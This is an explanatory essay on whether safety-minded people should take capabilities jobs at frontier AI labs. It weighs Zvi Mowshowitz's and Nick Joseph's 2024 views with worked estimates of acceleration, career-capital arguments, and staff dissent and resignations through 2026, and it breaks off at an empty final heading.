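# Nick Joseph and Zvi Mowshowitz on whether safety-minded people should take capabilities jobs at frontier AI labs

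## What Mowshowitz and Joseph said in 2024

Some of the people best qualified to build advanced AI fear that it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They disagree about whether someone with that fear should take a job at a company building it. In 2024, Rob Wiblin interviewed two people with opposing views on this for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, said that people who share his view of the danger should not help build the most powerful models. Nick Joseph, who led model training at the AI company Anthropic, said that such work can be right for someone who has examined the company's plan and believes in it.

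### Capabilities roles and safety roles

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career guide that 80,000 Hours published in 2023 and substantially updated in August 2024, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders that summer.

A safety role at such a lab is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Some people in these roles work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) or interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model). Others test for dangerous abilities, write the company's rules for releasing models, or protect models from theft. A capabilities role mainly makes the lab's models more powerful. The objection to capabilities work is acceleration, meaning that dangerous AI could arrive sooner and leave everyone less time to make it safe.

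Pre-training is the clearest case of capabilities work. Joseph, whose team does it, told 80,000 Hours that in this stage a model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. He said it has in many cases taken perhaps 99% of the computing power that goes into a model. Other teams then fine-tune the result into a helpful assistant. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power and data, and 80,000 Hours judged that this scaling probably does more than any other work to bring forward transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. On that view, fine-tuning and building applications do less to bring it forward, although good products attract the investment that pays for further scaling.

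The two kinds of job overlap in places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Most researchers class it as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field.

### Two interviews and no debate

80,000 Hours released its episode with Mowshowitz, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, on 11 April 2024. He was an outside observer who had spent the previous two years tracking AI developments in great detail. He had also founded Balsa Research, a think tank that looks for neglected failures in American policy.

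Wiblin interviewed Joseph on 30 May. The episode, Wiblin and Harris's *Whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task* (2024), came out on 22 August. Most of it concerns Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. Towards the end, Wiblin asked Joseph about Mowshowitz's objection to capabilities roles.

Mowshowitz and Joseph never argued with each other. Joseph responded to a summary from Wiblin, who told him that Mowshowitz strongly opposed people taking roles that push the frontier forward, especially at leading companies, because such roles leave less time to solve the safety problems. Wiblin added that Mowshowitz was probably most sympathetic to Anthropic, but left out the conditions under which Mowshowitz had said a job there could be defensible. Joseph was therefore answering a somewhat stricter position than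 Mowshowitz's own. When Wiblin pressed him further on Mowshowitz's behalf, he told Joseph he was guessing at what Mowshowitz would say.

### What Mowshowitz ruled out, and what he allowed

Wiblin had asked Mowshowitz first about safety roles and then about other jobs at the labs. Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that you can take a safety role at any lab, including OpenAI, if you have looked into the lab and concluded that it does legitimate safety work, if that work will not in effect end up as capabilities work, and if your job is to do it.

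Mowshowitz most strongly criticized taking a job at OpenAI or DeepMind to build the next frontier model and justifying it by the influence or career capital it will bring (career capital means skills, connections and reputation that make later work more effective). He called this "indefensible and insane" for anyone who holds "anything like" his view of the risk. He estimated that hundreds of people, perhaps the low thousands, were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways, and said they were doing a bad thing. He did not say they were bad people, since presumably they see the world differently.

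Wiblin asked whether good done later could make up for harm done now. Mowshowitz thought that was the wrong way to decide. He said nobody should work for the tobacco company Philip Morris now so that they can do good later. He would accept a busy person who flies by private jet and buys carbon offsets for each flight, but not one who flies by private jet now and promises to take up climate advocacy after making a trillion dollars. He declined to forbid every job that does some harm, but he asked people to get their career capital somewhere other than among the 2,000 or so people who, in his view, do the most destructive work available per unit of effort. His test was to imagine a job that does equal damage, visibly and immediately, to people alive today, and to ask whether you would take it.

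That argument can persuade only people who already agree that frontier work is very harmful, as Mowshowitz readily granted. Someone who thinks that advancing the frontier is good, or makes no difference, can accept everything he said about tobacco and still take the job. His own view of the danger had not softened by August 2026, when he recorded *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that even doing everything basically right would leave a large chance of things going badly, unless countries cooperated to a degree with little precedent.

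Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that one can reasonably consider a position "at Anthropic, specifically", though people often summarise him as opposing every capabilities job at every lab. He said the applicant must think independently, talk to the people there, evaluate what they are doing and learn things that outsiders do not know. They must also be "willing to walk out the door immediately" if the company asks for something that is not actually good. He mentioned this option separately from safety positions, so it seems to cover other jobs at Anthropic too, though he never said that it covers pre-training.

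Mowshowitz's exception for Anthropic is narrow. In the same conversation, he named it alongside OpenAI and DeepMind as a place where people advance the capabilities frontier. He admired how seriously Anthropic's staff took the risk, but said he had been "confused about Anthropic for a long time". When Wiblin asked whether safety-minded people should boost whichever lab looks most promising, he answered that the world was nowhere near a position where that would make sense, and that many people had fooled themselves with this kind of reasoning. He seems to oppose taking frontier capabilities jobs by default, but to accept that an applicant to Anthropic may try to show that their case is different.

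Mowshowitz called himself a moderate, with some justification. He knew people who refused to deal with the labs for any reason, or to build AI products at all, and he thought those positions highly reasonable. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is stricter than he is, even on safety roles. It supports alignment research in itself, but argues that a lab will use any such research for capabilities wherever it can, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. At the other extreme, Wiblin said that some people whose advice he normally finds sound think it insane *not* to take almost any role at a leading lab.

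### Joseph's answer

Joseph went into AI because of its risks. He told 80,000 Hours that he had planned to do a PhD in economics and work on global poverty, until people he met during an internship at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, urged him to worry about superintelligent AI. He lost arguments with them for a few years before he changed course. He learned to do machine learning research at Vicarious, an AI company that had turned towards robotics. While he was there, 80,000 Hours pushed him to start working directly on safety. OpenAI rejected him twice for a safety job before hiring him on his third try. For eight months he mostly studied how models that write code were likely to progress. He found this frightening because such models are a first step towards AI that improves itself.

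Then OpenAI's safety team leads left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he followed. Anthropic had not yet built its software for training models, and Joseph found he was best at making training run faster. He described this as capabilities work, because faster training produces a better model. He began managing the pre-training team when it had five people, and by May 2024 he managed more than 40. He was still leading pre-training in May 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined his team to start a group that uses Claude models to speed up pre-training research.

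People who defend a capabilities job as preparation usually mean working on capabilities first and safety afterwards. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he was "pretty sceptical" of this career capital argument, mainly because the field is growing so fast that the best time to have an effect is now. He said he probably agreed with Mowshowitz on this point.

Joseph defended the direct impact of the work, which he thought helps keep a safety-minded lab at the frontier. He did not see capabilities and safety as separate, competing tracks, because much safety research depends on having the newest models. He conceded that there is "a risk you are speeding them up", referring to AI capabilities, and that a person doing this work could be creating something really dangerous. But he did not think the decision was as simple as refusing the work. He said applicants should think through to the moment when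 someone trains artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) and ask how their own work will have affected what happens then.

Since few people can answer that from an armchair, Joseph suggested some enquiries to make before taking a capabilities job at any lab:

- Ask people there for their theory of change, meaning the steps by which they expect capabilities work to lead to a better outcome, and see whether you agree with it.
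- Ask the lab's safety team, and safety researchers elsewhere, whether they think the work is a good thing to do.
- Look at the lab's track record and governance, and judge whether it will really act on that theory over the next five years.
- Come to your best judgement, then keep re-evaluating it and asking other people as you go.

The outside researchers' opinions probably deserve the most weight, because everyone inside has already decided that the lab is a good place to work. Joseph himself was reassured by insiders. He felt much better about his job after Anthropic's safety researchers spent two weeks helping his team with a problem before the launch of Claude 3 Opus.

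Joseph also had a stake in the question. Shortly before Wiblin raised Mowshowitz's objection, Joseph had told listeners that his team was hiring research engineers to find ways of improving models, and quite a few performance engineers to make them run efficiently on custom chips. This gave him reason to find such jobs defensible, so applicants should check his account of Anthropic against other people's. It counts in his favour that he gave up the career capital argument, which would have helped him recruit.

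Joseph's advice overlaps with much of what Mowshowitz said about Anthropic. Both told applicants to talk to the people involved, look at what the lab actually does and make up their own minds. They differed on what to do if someone comes to judge the lab unfavorably. Mowshowitz said people should only go if they were ready to leave at once. When Wiblin asked which work at Anthropic he would be wary of contributing to, Joseph could think of none. He said that if he believed the company was doing something bad for the world, he would write a document making his case and send it to the person responsible. He thought merely opting out would change little, because "someone else will just do it". Joseph told applicants to keep reassessing but named no finding that should make them quit, so anyone who follows his advice would do well to decide on one before they start.

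### The advice from 80,000 Hours

Mowshowitz had opened by saying that 80,000 Hours' guidelines on this question were "very wrong". Wiblin replied that the guidance amounted to saying the matter is complicated, and that the people the organisation asks for advice, who agree on most career questions, were "all across the map" on this one. 80,000 Hours formally recommends "it's complicated", after three surveys of people it considers experts. It says that a job at a frontier lab is the best option for some readers, but that some of these roles might be extremely harmful. It advises readers to choose both the role and the company carefully, and to be willing to leave.

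Its default position on capabilities work is close to Mowshowitz's. It calls it "pretty reasonable" to refuse work that mainly speeds up progress to transformative AI while nobody knows how to build such AI safely. But it does not treat that rule as always decisive. It accepts that helping an unusually responsible company could reduce the risk overall, so it does not rule out Joseph's argument. It is more positive about career capital than either guest, and lists the frontier labs among the best places to gain it.

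## How much one more researcher speeds up AI

Mowshowitz thinks refusing a capabilities role slows AI development, because few people do this work and the labs cannot easily find more of them. If he is wrong about that, an applicant who refuses gives up a good job and barely slows development.

### Who would have done the work instead

Mowshowitz distinguished AI work in general from building the best possible next model at a leading lab. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had fewer than 1,000 employees, that only a fraction of them worked on GPT-5 and similar products, and that Anthropic and DeepMind were similar. With perhaps 2,000 people advancing the frontier worldwide, each new person is a noticeable share of the total.

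As Mowshowitz understood it, frontier labs set a threshold of ability and compete for everyone above it. If a qualified applicant turns a lab down, the lab has no replacement, so each good recruit adds to its staff without displacing anyone. A company with a fixed number of openings would instead hire the runner-up and lose only the difference in quality between the two. He allowed that the labs could not absorb tens of thousands of qualified people, but he did not think they had that many to choose from.

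Joseph's account of Anthropic supports this premise. He told 80,000 Hours that people and time, more than computing power or data, were probably the company's main bottlenecks. He had borrowed the safety researchers before the Claude 3 Opus launch because his own team had nobody free. That shortage is hard to reconcile with his remark that if he opted out of a piece of work, someone else would do it, because in a lab short of people, a colleague can usually take over a project only by dropping another.

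The 80,000 Hours career guide also gives replaceability little weight. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but an offer is still a reason to think you would do the job better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent. The guide adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This last reason is weak, because ignoring replaceability amounts to setting it at zero, and a rough guess would be better.

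Replaceability matters a great deal for applicants who would otherwise do similar work at a rival lab. If labs compete for a limited pool of people, an applicant who joins Anthropic instead of OpenAI leaves the total amount of frontier work about the same. Mowshowitz's argument applies in full only to people who would otherwise stay out of frontier work.

### One in 2,000 or one in 6,000

Wiblin granted for the sake of argument that speeding up capabilities is harmful, but doubted that one person adds much. People worried about AI have long complained that capabilities work gets far more resources than safety work. If they are right, he said, one more person must add proportionally much less to capabilities than they could to safety. A few years in a capabilities role might then be justified if they actually lead to a career in safety.

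In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of 11 replies from people the organisation considered well informed, one adviser estimated how much one more researcher speeds up AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase that number by 1/6,000. The adviser expected the benefits to safety to be much larger, because a concerned person who learns the field might go on to lead a new area of safety research or shape a lab's decisions. The adviser also believed that losing some time today would do little harm to safety, but said that the argument does not cover big actors such as labs and funders.

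NeurIPS authors are a poor stand-in for the people Mowshowitz was talking about. Another adviser in the collection thought that most academic machine learning does not address the bottlenecks to AGI, such as training large models more efficiently. People on pre-training teams do work on those bottlenecks, and they form a smaller group. That group has grown quickly. Joseph guessed that tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, and thousands by 2024.

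Both fractions also depend on treating researchers as interchangeable. One adviser objected that talent is extremely concentrated, and that top researchers and engineers account for large amounts of progress single-handedly. Another thought that the marginal impact of an engineer or researcher is usually small and easy to outweigh. Both could be right if most hires have little effect but a few have a very large one. Applicants rarely know in advance which kind they will be, so an estimate of their impact has to include the small chance of a large effect. A one-in-a-thousand chance of having an idea that brings AGI six months closer would, on its own, make the expected date about four hours earlier.

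### A worked example

Converting the estimates from fractions to hours makes them easier to judge. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of people doing frontier work and a measures how much extra people help. If a were 1, doubling the staff would double the speed. Joseph said that doubling a team never gets twice as much done, because communication takes up more of everyone's time. Some experiments also have to be run one after another, however many people are available, so a is less than 1.

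One extra person raises the speed by a fraction of about a/N. Let d be the share of that person's work that others would have done anyway, and let T be the time left until dangerous AI exists at the current pace. If the person stays for the whole period, the date moves forward by about

T × a × (1 − d) / N

With T = 5 years and a = 0.5, which means that doubling the staff makes progress about 41% faster, the results are:

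| People who take or decline the job | N | d | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 | about 11 hours |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.5 | about 2 hours |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0 | about 3 months |

The choice of N explains more of the gap between the 11-hour and 2-hour estimates than replaceability does. Tripling N divides the estimate by three, while assuming that others would have done half the work divides it by two. Someone who stays for two of the five years moves the date by about four hours instead of 11.

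The three months in the last row is 200 times the 11 hours. The effect looks negligible to someone deciding about their own job, but 80,000 Hours advises many such people, so the bottom row is closer to the right one for it. If 200 people refused, the labs would probably lower their hiring threshold, which would make the delay somewhat shorter. It is legitimate to count the effect of one job or of many, as long as harms and benefits are counted the same way. An applicant who counts only the harm of one job cannot weigh it against all the good that the whole lab does.

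Recent models of AI research give some support for a = 0.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in the search for better algorithms. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. But these exponents describe software progress. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and an extra researcher does little to speed that up. Cotra's figures imply that software accounted for between half and two-thirds of overall progress before AI did much of the research, which would cut the 11 hours to between five and seven.

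### Wiblin's one-for-one trade

Everyone who works on safety loses those hours, so even a small change in the date does some harm. Wiblin asked Mowshowitz to weigh that harm directly by considering whether the world would be better off if OpenAI hired two equally able people, one for the GPT-5 team and one for the Superalignment team, which worked on aligning much more capable AI until OpenAI dissolved it in 2024.

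Wiblin suspected that it was. Mowshowitz guessed that it was not, though he said he had not thought about it much and doubted that anyone would ever be offered such a trade. He reasoned that OpenAI's alignment researchers belonged to a larger pool of people who cooperate across many organisations, so one more made little difference. He thought an extra person on the company's capabilities team mattered more because that team was in some sense alone at the front of the race.

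Suppose that S people work on safety, with the same diminishing returns. One more safety researcher raises the rate of safety progress by a fraction a/S, while one more capabilities researcher shortens the time available, and so reduces the total amount of safety work, by a fraction a/N. Adding one of each therefore increases the total amount of safety work if N is larger than S. With, say, 1,000 people in safety, Wiblin is right if there are 2,000 people at the frontier, but Mowshowitz is right if a single team of 300 sets the pace. Mowshowitz's own figure of 2,000 therefore counts against his guess, unless at least as many people worked on safety.

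This calculation treats time as valuable only for the research people do in it. But governments also need time to respond, and one of the anonymous advisers pointed out that some alignment problems take years of sequential work, even with an AGI to study. If so, losing time does more harm than the formula implies, and Mowshowitz's guess looks more plausible. The trade also assumes that both people start at the same time. Taking the capabilities job first and hoping to move to safety later is riskier.

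### Would a slower pace help?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe still doubt that holding back research on models would help. One reason is compute overhang. On this view, the world's supply of computing power keeps growing whatever the labs do, so slower work on algorithms would leave more of it unused, and progress would be very fast once someone worked out how to use it. People would have less time to adapt and to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. 80,000 Hours considers this possible. It also notes that OpenAI has made a related case for developing and deploying AI early, but that Sam Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures undermined that case.

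Mowshowitz gave the overhang argument some weight. His main reply was that better models make chips more valuable, so companies make more of them and put more effort into improving them. Racing ahead would then add to the overhang it was supposed to use up. He also thought that labs build up detailed expertise through years of practice, so software does not automatically advance as far as the hardware allows. He said that people who really believed only hardware mattered should be trying to slow it down, and asked why they were working at OpenAI.

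That last question is a fair test of sincerity, but it does not refute the argument. Wiblin pointed out that the chip industry is enormous and extends far beyond AI, so one person would struggle to slow it. The point about demand is stronger, but how much it matters depends on how quickly chip supply responds to better models, which Mowshowitz did not estimate.

Wiblin reported a different doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano would welcome a slowdown across the whole field, with everyone working only Mondays and Tuesdays. Since nobody can arrange that, he thought it unclear whether slowing things a little in one place achieves much. This is a serious objection to relying on one lab to hold back. If its closest rival is three months behind, slowing the leader can delay dangerous AI by about three months at most. The objection has less force against a single refusal,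 because the 11 hours are well within that limit and a rival cannot hire someone who has left frontier work altogether.

### When AI does part of the research

These headcounts all date from 2024 or earlier. Cotra says the labs' human workforce is still growing at roughly its old exponential rate, so N is probably well above 2,000 now. If N were 10,000, the 11 hours would shrink to about two. The labs still compete for well-known researchers, as Karpathy's move to Anthropic in May 2026 suggests, but they now get much of their extra labour from AI.

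Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. As The State of AI pointed out, this figure measures code, not how many people the company needs. It also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Thomas Kwa tried to estimate that in a note that METR (2026) published in July. In his model, if researchers spend half their time coding, AI lets them produce eight times as much code, and nothing else speeds up, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

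The most direct evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become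 more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments too.

Labour must have sped up by more than the overall pace, since it is only one input. Cotra estimates very roughly that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by ten, as if each of them had ten days for every day that passes. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. But this does not by itself make a new recruit more important, because if AI multiplies everyone's output by ten, the recruit's share of the work is still a/N.

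Faster progress reduces T. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, less than a year away. With T at one year and N at 2,000, one person moves the date by about two hours. That is the same fraction of the remaining time as before, but the remaining time may be more valuable now that there is less of it.

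How much a particular recruit matters depends on whether AI can do their job. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, rated models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In METR's original results that length doubled every four months, and in the update models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work. They do worse at work that calls for judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

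Automation therefore probably lowers the effect of an extra engineer whose work AI agents could do instead. In 2024 Joseph estimated that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger at engineering than at research, and engineers were the people he was most excited to hire. If agents can now write and test the same code, d is higher for an engineer like that than it was in 2024. A shortage of computing power would lower the engineer's effect further, because a lab that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from another person's ideas.

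A researcher who is unusually good at choosing which experiments to run could speed up AI more now than in 2024, because agents can carry out more of that person's ideas and few others can supply ideas as good. People who improve the automation itself, as Karpathy's group is trying to do for pre-training, may have an even larger effect, since a better tool speeds up everyone who uses it and helps them build the next one. Mowshowitz's objection now applies most strongly to these applicants, and less to many of the engineers Joseph was recruiting in 2024.

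## Whether the job yields skills or influence that help safety

Even a few hours of acceleration needs an offsetting benefit to justify it. People who fear AI but still want a capabilities job usually hope to gain skills they can later use on safety, or influence over what the lab does.

### Capabilities first, safety later

Wiblin asked Mowshowitz how anywhere else could teach cutting-edge AI research faster than OpenAI or a similar company. 80,000 Hours rates the labs highly for career capital because they build the most advanced models and employ many of the people who will shape how AI turns out. Career capital matters most early in a career, when a junior employee has little direct impact.

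One of the anonymous advisers consulted by 80,000 Hours thought that the skills a junior person gains probably do more good than their work does harm, even if capabilities work is fairly harmful overall. The adviser made an exception for jobs such as raising money for a lab or building excitement about its results, which can boost capabilities a great deal and teach little that a safety team needs.

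Joseph doubted the career capital argument because the field was growing so fast. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become better at his job since 2021 but probably had far more potential for impact back then. He also thought the field was too young to need long preparation. Anthropic had hired a surprising number of theoretical physicists who had spent only some months learning to program well. He advised people who wanted a particular role to start doing the work in public, for example by writing a good evaluation and posting it online. If people can learn enough outside a lab to get hired, they don't need a capabilities job to learn it. Joseph had learned machine learning before he joined a lab.

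His last reason was time. Someone who expects AGI in five years and spends two of them learning has three left. To break even, they must achieve about 1.7 times as much in each of those three years as they would in a year of safety work without the training. If there is only a 50% chance that they ever move to safety, the figure is 3.3. With 20 years to go, the figures would be 1.1 and 2.2. The case for building skills first therefore gets weaker as AGI gets closer. If AGI were less than a year away, as in Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation from 2026, a two-year apprenticeship would end after it arrived.

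This comparison assumes that the person could start safety work immediately, but many cannot. A researcher about to join a lab's safety team wrote, in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, that many more people want such jobs than the teams can hire. For someone rejected by every safety team, three years of safety work later are better than none. But the same competition makes a later move into safety less likely.

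Mowshowitz conceded to 80,000 Hours that people learn more, and faster, at the frontier. But he thought this argument for working there "proves too much", since it would excuse joining almost any harmful project. He said that almost any other company building things with AI also teaches useful skills, and that its staff add far less to the danger. He was sceptical of career capital in general, and thought that people who can build things get into the right places without a famous employer on their CV. That may be too optimistic for anyone who needs experience of very large training runs, which few other companies can offer.

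His doubts about the later move are harder to answer. After several years in capabilities, people may no longer want to work on safety, or the lab may not let them expand its safety team. And as the safety field grows, each new person adds less to it. Wiblin's example was a move to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved within months of the interview. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead.

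### Harm now for good later

For anyone who thinks frontier work is harmful, Mowshowitz's moral objection would still apply even if the later move were certain. His examples of Philip Morris and the private jet depend on when the good happens. Carbon offsets compensate for the harm as it occurs, whereas someone who promises to do advocacy later may no longer want to when the time comes.

Wiblin had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how the industry thinks, and later used that knowledge at an advocacy organisation. He could not dismiss the idea outright. Mowshowitz said the thought made him sick, because from the advocates' own point of view they were helping to run a torture factory. He said it might even be the right choice for someone confident of sticking to the plan, and he did not object to going undercover to photograph the conditions.

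80,000 Hours shares his suspicion of such plans, which people can use to justify unethical acts, but considers it "too extreme and dogmatic" to rule out ever doing harm as part of a plan to do more good. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, it advises by default against careers that directly cause significant harm, even for the greater good. People tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they stand to gain money or status, and they overlook harms to their character and reputation. There is often a harmless job that is almost as good.

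It also offers rough thresholds for how far the benefits should exceed the harm. By its estimate, many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though the figure might be 10 or 1,000 depending on one's moral views. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough. When the benefits are between one and 100 times the harm, it advises against the job if the people harmed have not consented, or if harming them is the means to the good result.

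Under the illustrative figures from the last section, two years in a capabilities job bring dangerous AI forward by about four hours, so everyone in safety loses four hours of work. If the person then joins a safety field of 1,000 people, three years there add the equivalent of about 13 hours of the whole field's work. The benefit is about three times the harm, or one and a half times if the person has only a 50% chance of moving to safety work.

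That is a net gain for someone who would otherwise have done no safety work, but it falls far short of 100. Whether this is enough depends on whether acceleration counts as a side effect. The recruit only wants the skills, and would be just as happy if the model never improved. But the lab is paying for a better model, and the people it endangers have not consented. On balance, the test supports Mowshowitz's default but does not make it absolute. An unusually able safety researcher could do far more than 13 hours' worth of good, but few people can know in advance that they will be one.

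### A worried voice inside the lab

The other hope is to influence the lab while working there. Wiblin, who was sceptical of this case himself, put it to Mowshowitz. The argument is that if everyone who fears extinction will only work on a lab's safety team, the rest of the staff will be people who do not fear it, and the lab's culture will dismiss the concern.

Mowshowitz again compared the plan to working at a factory farm. He said no animal advocate would join one to argue for slightly bigger cages on the grounds that otherwise nobody there would care about animals. Wiblin answered that nobody really knows how dangerous AI is, so people's views can shift as evidence comes in, whereas people at a meat company have mostly made up their minds. Mowshowitz conceded only that this made the plan "marginally less crazy".

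Wiblin's argument is stronger here. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. An employee who raises the danger at one of these companies is appealing to a concern the company has already acknowledged, which the advocate in the meat company cannot do.

Mowshowitz had two further objections that don't depend on the analogy. He thought colleagues would not believe you if you told them the job was horribly bad, because if you really thought so, you would not spend every day trying to create AGI. He also thought you would learn to keep quiet. You would moderate your views and wait for the right moment, but "your moment never comes, you never do anything". Wiblin largely agreed with this second objection, since there is always a plausible reason to wait until you have more influence, and by then you may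 no longer believe what you meant to say.

Joseph preferred a memo to opting out partly because he wanted Anthropic to work as one team, not as two camps each hoping the other would fail. Mowshowitz also wanted staff to argue their case, as long as they stayed ready to leave. Since 2023, staff at the labs have both argued and left, often in public.

### What staff have changed since 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. Wiblin cited this as a sign of how much influence staff can have, but the staff used that influence to defeat the board responsible for OpenAI's nonprofit mission. 80,000 Hours concluded that the episode casts doubt on whether OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first. Staff pressure favors whatever most of the staff want.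 That might be a reason for people worried about safety to join in large numbers, but it gives any one of them little power.

In spring 2024, several senior people on OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power and reportedly did not deliver it. Outsiders learned something important from the resignations, but OpenAI still dissolved the team.

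Until that May, OpenAI had also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

Staff spoke out much more after that. By November 2025, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports building it. In July 2026, about a thousand workers from those companies, Meta and others signed a letter to the US government (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). The signers wanted the government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7 Los Angeles,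 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI employees contributed 394 of the signatures. The letter is hard to reconcile with the prediction that worried people inside the labs learn to keep quiet, although signing alongside hundreds of colleagues takes less courage than objecting alone.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped bring about these changes. A company spokesperson instead credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the labs told Curi that executives were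 also adapting to a political backlash. Staff pressure probably contributed, but outsiders can't say how much. The changes concern lobbying and legislation, and none of them slowed the training of a model.

Curi attributes the researchers' leverage to their scarcity, which has driven pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Mowshowitz thinks each recruit speeds up AI, also because researchers are scarce. A researcher the lab cannot replace does more harm by joining than a junior engineer does, but also has more power once inside. One of the advisers consulted by 80,000 Hours accordingly favoured taking a capabilities role to lobby for safety only if the role is very senior. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, even safety staff should expect to shift their own team's views more easily than the organisation's.

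There are also limits to what a lab will tolerate. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, disputed this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time, some of which OpenAI was still working out during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been seeking agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported this. The three wrote that staff had been free to disagree openly until that week, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. It is unclear whether dissent played any part in the firings, but the remaining staff may censor themselves anyway if they cannot tell what OpenAI will tolerate.

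### A memo or a resignation

The closest test of Joseph's view that opting out changes little came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Joseph's company, Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years there and at OpenAI doing research in pre-training, Joseph's own field. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, where he led Superalignment.

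Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted many messages inside Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns while keeping their jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

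The work went on without Coxon, as Joseph would have expected. But his resignation drew public statements from senior people that a private memo probably would not have, and his years in pre-training made him hard to dismiss. That credibility is an odd form of career capital, since he could use it only by leaving. It also counts against Mowshowitz's claim that nobody would believe a person who had done such work, though Coxon made his case as he resigned rather than as a colleague who was staying.

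Public cases probably make memos look less effective than they are, because outsiders never hear about the memos that change a company's course, while a writer whose memo fails may resign and explain why. Memos and the threat of resignation also work better together, since a manager has more reason to take a memo seriously if the writer might otherwise leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got their way by threatening to leave, and most of them didn't have to do it.

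### Changed minds

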